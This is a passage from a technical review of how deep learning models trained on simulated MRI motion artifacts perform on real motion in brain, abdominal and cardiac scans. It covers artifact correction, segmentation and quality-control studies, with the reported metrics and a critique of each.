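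Shaw's team also trained a correction network. On simulated motion, it reduced the median absolute error by 21%, from 0.00434 to 0.00343. On 98 of the real pairs, it reduced the error by less than 2%, from 0.00302 to 0.00297, which was not statistically significant. Some of the real error came from misalignment and noise, so the true gap between simulated and real motion is smaller than these figures imply. But the team also saw that the network mainly blurred the real scans and couldn't recover lost detail.

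A clearer comparison comes from Safari, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Artifact-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning for 3D Brain MRI Motion Artifact Reduction*. They used TorchIO to corrupt brain scans from two research collections, with ten movements of up to 2° and 2 mm per scan. A supervised network trained on pairs of corrupted scans and their clean originals. A self-supervised method did without such pairs and worked in three stages:

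1. An encoder learns to tell corrupted scans from clean scans of other people.
2. A second network uses what the encoder learned to add similar artifacts to clean scans.
3. A third network learns to remove those artifacts.

The researchers tested both methods on MR-ART, for which Nárai and colleagues asked volunteers to nod on command. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

| Method | Simulated motion | Real motion, milder | Real motion, stronger |
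|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21.87 | 26.01 | 24.50 |
| Supervised, simulated motion only | 24.56 | 25.05 | 24.09 |
| Self-supervised, simulated motion only | 23.81 | 25.59 | 24.72 |
| Self-supervised, adapted to MR-ART | – | 26.90 | 26.11 |
| Supervised, fine-tuned on real MR-ART pairs | – | 27.37 | 26.36 |

The supervised network did best on simulated motion, but on real motion its output was further from the still scan than the uncorrected image was. A stress test with the same TorchIO settings would have shown a gain of 2.7 decibels for this network. Testing a model with the simulator used to make its training data is therefore a poor guide to its performance on real motion.

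Before adaptation, the self-supervised method's PSNR at the milder level was 0.4 decibels below that of the uncorrected scans, while its other two image scores improved very slightly. Safari's team is therefore generous in describing the method as generalising robustly even without adaptation.

The clear gains came after further training on MR-ART's scans with motion, without the matching still scans. The scans with motion also show what images from that scanner look like. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two, so the network may have needed to adapt to the scanner's images more than to real motion.

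Improving the images did not always make measurements much more accurate. In 20 volunteers, correction lowered the average volume error for the central corpus callosum (part of the fibre bundle that joins the two halves of the brain) from 6.2% to 2.8% at the milder level. But the standard deviation between people barely changed, from 15.4% to 14.0%. The typical error for one person, which combines the average and the spread, fell only from about 17% to 14%.

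Safari's two networks ranked in opposite order on simulated and real motion. Wang and colleagues' results could show similar reversals, because they applied three correction methods to both simulated motion and their paired real scans. Two of the methods, alternating optimisation and MotionTTT, estimate the head's position during each burst of measurements and then reconstruct the image. The third, a stack of U-Nets, turns a corrupted image directly into a cleaner one.

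In the examples Wang and colleagues show, all three methods left fewer artifacts after simulated motion than after real motion of similar severity. They don't report how well the methods' rankings on simulated and real motion agree, and three methods would be too few to tell.

A simulated comparison could also be biased in favour of the first two methods. They assume a single head position within each burst, and the simulator moved the head only between bursts, so the simulated data fit that assumption exactly. A real head can also move during a burst. The U-Nets don't estimate head positions, so they have less to gain from the match.

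Simulated motion worked much better for training a network to score image quality. Wang's team trained MoMRISim on pairs of images with different amounts of simulated motion, so that it could score how closely a corrected scan resembles the still one. On scans with moderate to severe real motion, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with one person's judgements of the remaining artifacts. DreamSim, an existing measure for ordinary pictures, also correlated strongly with those judgements, so the simulated motion may have added little.

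### Correction in the abdomen

*NIMARC-MRI* trained a U-Net on abdominal scans of 100 patients from a centre in northern Nigeria. To mimic breathing, the simulation warped each image, most strongly near the diaphragm, and blended in a shifted copy with a weight of about 20%. It also added slight shifts, blur, noise and signal loss at edges. On simulated motion, the network raised SSIM from 0.816 to 0.863.

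A radiologist and a radiographer rated images from the 25 scans with real motion on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which images the network had corrected. The average rating barely changed (4.06 before correction and 4.04 after, P = 0.91). Six scans improved, twelve stayed the same and seven got worse.

Most of these scans were too mildly affected to improve much. But a useful correction method should also leave good scans alone, and this one degraded more of them than it improved.

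The paper's explanation is that the simulated motion was too mild, which is hard to reconcile with real scans in which the motion was also mostly mild. A mismatch in the type of motion seems a likelier cause. This scan collects each slice in less than a second, a fraction of one breath, so breathing has little time to produce the repeated copies of the anatomy that the simulator adds.

The warping is also a problem because a single slice doesn't show where the liver would have been without it, so the network has no basis for reversing it. Training to minimise the average absolute error then favours blurring any edge whose position is uncertain. One of the paper's examples does show over-smoothed blood vessels in the liver after correction.

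The researchers also applied the network to 79 scans from a slower sequence that follows the patient's breathing. After correction, SSIM with the same patients' fast scans rose from 0.334 to 0.404. In a blinded reading of 20 cases, the median rating was 3 both before and after correction, so scans that weren't already good also failed to improve. However, the two sequences differ in contrast as well as motion, and the higher SSIM may reflect smoothing more than removal of motion.

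### Quality control

A quality-control network only has to recognise an artifact, so its training examples don't have to match real ones in every detail. Loizillon and colleagues took networks trained on research scans with simulated motion, noise and poor contrast, and trained them further on 3660 scans from Paris hospitals that two raters had graded.

They tested the resulting system on 385 other hospital scans, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that a common class can't dominate. Balanced accuracy was above 87% for detecting bad scans and 79% for detecting moderate ones, which was 3.5 and 5 percentage points higher than the team's earlier system, trained without simulated artifacts. Simulation can therefore help even when there are thousands of real labels, but the overall grades combine three artifacts, so the gain can't be attributed to simulated motion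 alone.

The motion estimator from Bricout and colleagues had no real labels to learn from. They began with 4079 scans of children and young people, kept the 449 that looked almost free of motion, and made 300 simulated versions of each. The network learned to predict the size of the movement between head positions:

$$E=\sqrt{\tfrac15R_c^2\,\operatorname{tr}(A^\top A)+|\mathbf t+A\mathbf x_c|^2}$$

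$A$ is the rotation matrix of the movement minus the identity matrix, $\mathbf t$ is the shift, $\mathbf x_c$ is the centre of the volume, $R_c$ is a head radius of 82.5 mm, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A 2° rotation about the centre gives 1.8 mm, and adding a 2 mm shift raises this to 2.7 mm.

This score doesn't depend on when the head moved, so two scans with the same score can look quite different. That limits how exact the estimates can be, but ranking scans from least to most corrupted requires less precision. This may help explain why the best version reached a rank correlation of 0.71 on MR-ART, even though it was trained on scans of much younger people. Its training targets ranged from 0.01 to 4 mm, with all sizes about equally common.

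In *An efficient semi-supervised quality control system*, Ravi, Barkhof and colleagues choose artifact severity automatically, using generators that search for the weakest corruption at which a scan no longer passes as artifact-free. This is a sensible way to create borderline cases, which are the hardest to classify. They tested their detectors on generated artifacts and on real ones from a multiple sclerosis trial. Adding generated artifacts to the training data improved performance by up to 12.5 percentage points. This was the largest gain across several measures, and the system covers nine types of artifact, so the benefit for motion alone could be much smaller.

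### Breathing and the heart

The 2022 CMRxMotion challenge supplied heart scans with deliberate breathing motion of different strengths. The challenge doesn't compare simulated and real motion directly, but in *Respiratory Motion Artifact Simulation for DL application*, Amirrajab, Al Khalil and colleagues used its scans to test a network trained on simulated breathing. Their simulator shifts the whole image back and forth in one direction and takes each section of k-space from the image at a different position.

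They first trained a network to remove this simulated motion, then measured how much it changed the real scans. The amount of change differed between the worst images and the other two quality grades, though with a lot of overlap, and didn't differ significantly between the best and middle grades (P = 0.29). Training on simulated motion alone was therefore not enough for the network to grade real scans.

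Training on simulated motion was still a useful starting point. After further training on the challenge's own labels, the network graded 68% of the validation images correctly, compared with 58% for a network trained from scratch. Adjusting the decision threshold for severe motion raised this to 75%. Accuracy on the 120 test images was 62.5%, which placed third. Amirrajab and colleagues chose their final model on the validation images, so the validation accuracies were probably too high.

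Breathing is only one source of motion artifacts in heart scans. *Automatic CNN-based detection of cardiac MR motion artefacts using k-space data augmentation* also simulates mistriggering, where the scanner collects data at the wrong moment of the heartbeat. The study used scans of 3510 people and trained its network on examples of increasing difficulty. A detector trained only on simulated sliding motion could easily miss mistriggering, because the heart changes shape as it beats.

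### When training transfers

Safari and colleagues used only simulated motion and found that the severity of the training examples matters. When the test motion went up to 3° and 3 mm, a network trained on movements up to 2° and 2 mm scored 1.18 decibels lower than one trained on the larger range. At 7° and 7 mm, training on the matching range helped by only 0.49 decibels, probably because the motion had destroyed detail that no network could restore.

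Matching the severity of real motion means matching the damage to the image, which depends on more than the angle of movement. Olsson's team used nods of 15° to imitate MR-ART, while Safari's training movements went up to only 2°. Yet before correction, these simulated scans had a PSNR about 3 to 4 decibels lower than the real ones. In RandomMotion, the head doesn't return to its starting position between movements, so ten small movements can do more harm than a few brief nods. The comparison is rough because PSNR also depends on the dataset, but misalignment in the real pairs should have lowered the real scans' PSNR, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

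Safari's networks therefore seem to have been trained on heavier damage than MR-ART contains. This could explain why, before adaptation, both networks compared less favorably with no correction at the milder level than at the stronger one. Shaw's simulated scans also had larger errors than the real ones.

One remedy is to include many clean and lightly corrupted scans in the training data. Wang's team trained the U-Nets on twice as many slices without motion as with it, so that the networks would preserve good images. Half of the images used to train Shaw's best segmentation network had no added motion.

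Training a model on images from the scanner used for testing may matter as much as simulating movement realistically. Shaw trained and tested segmentation networks on the same archive, and Loizillon's detectors had already been trained on scans from the hospital group that supplied the test set. The MR-ART scans came from a scanner that was not in the original training data for Safari's correction method or Bricout's estimator. Safari's method needed further training on MR-ART scans, and Bricout's estimator needed added noise, blur and contrast changes.

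Most of the successful segmentation and quality-control results for motion come from 3D T1-weighted brain scans, where rigid motion is a good approximation. The weaker abdominal result may not be due to the organ alone, because that study attempted motion correction, which also transferred poorly from simulated to real motion in the brain. A fairer comparison would train one liver segmentation network with simulated rigid motion and another with simulated deforming motion, then test both on real scans with expert outlines.
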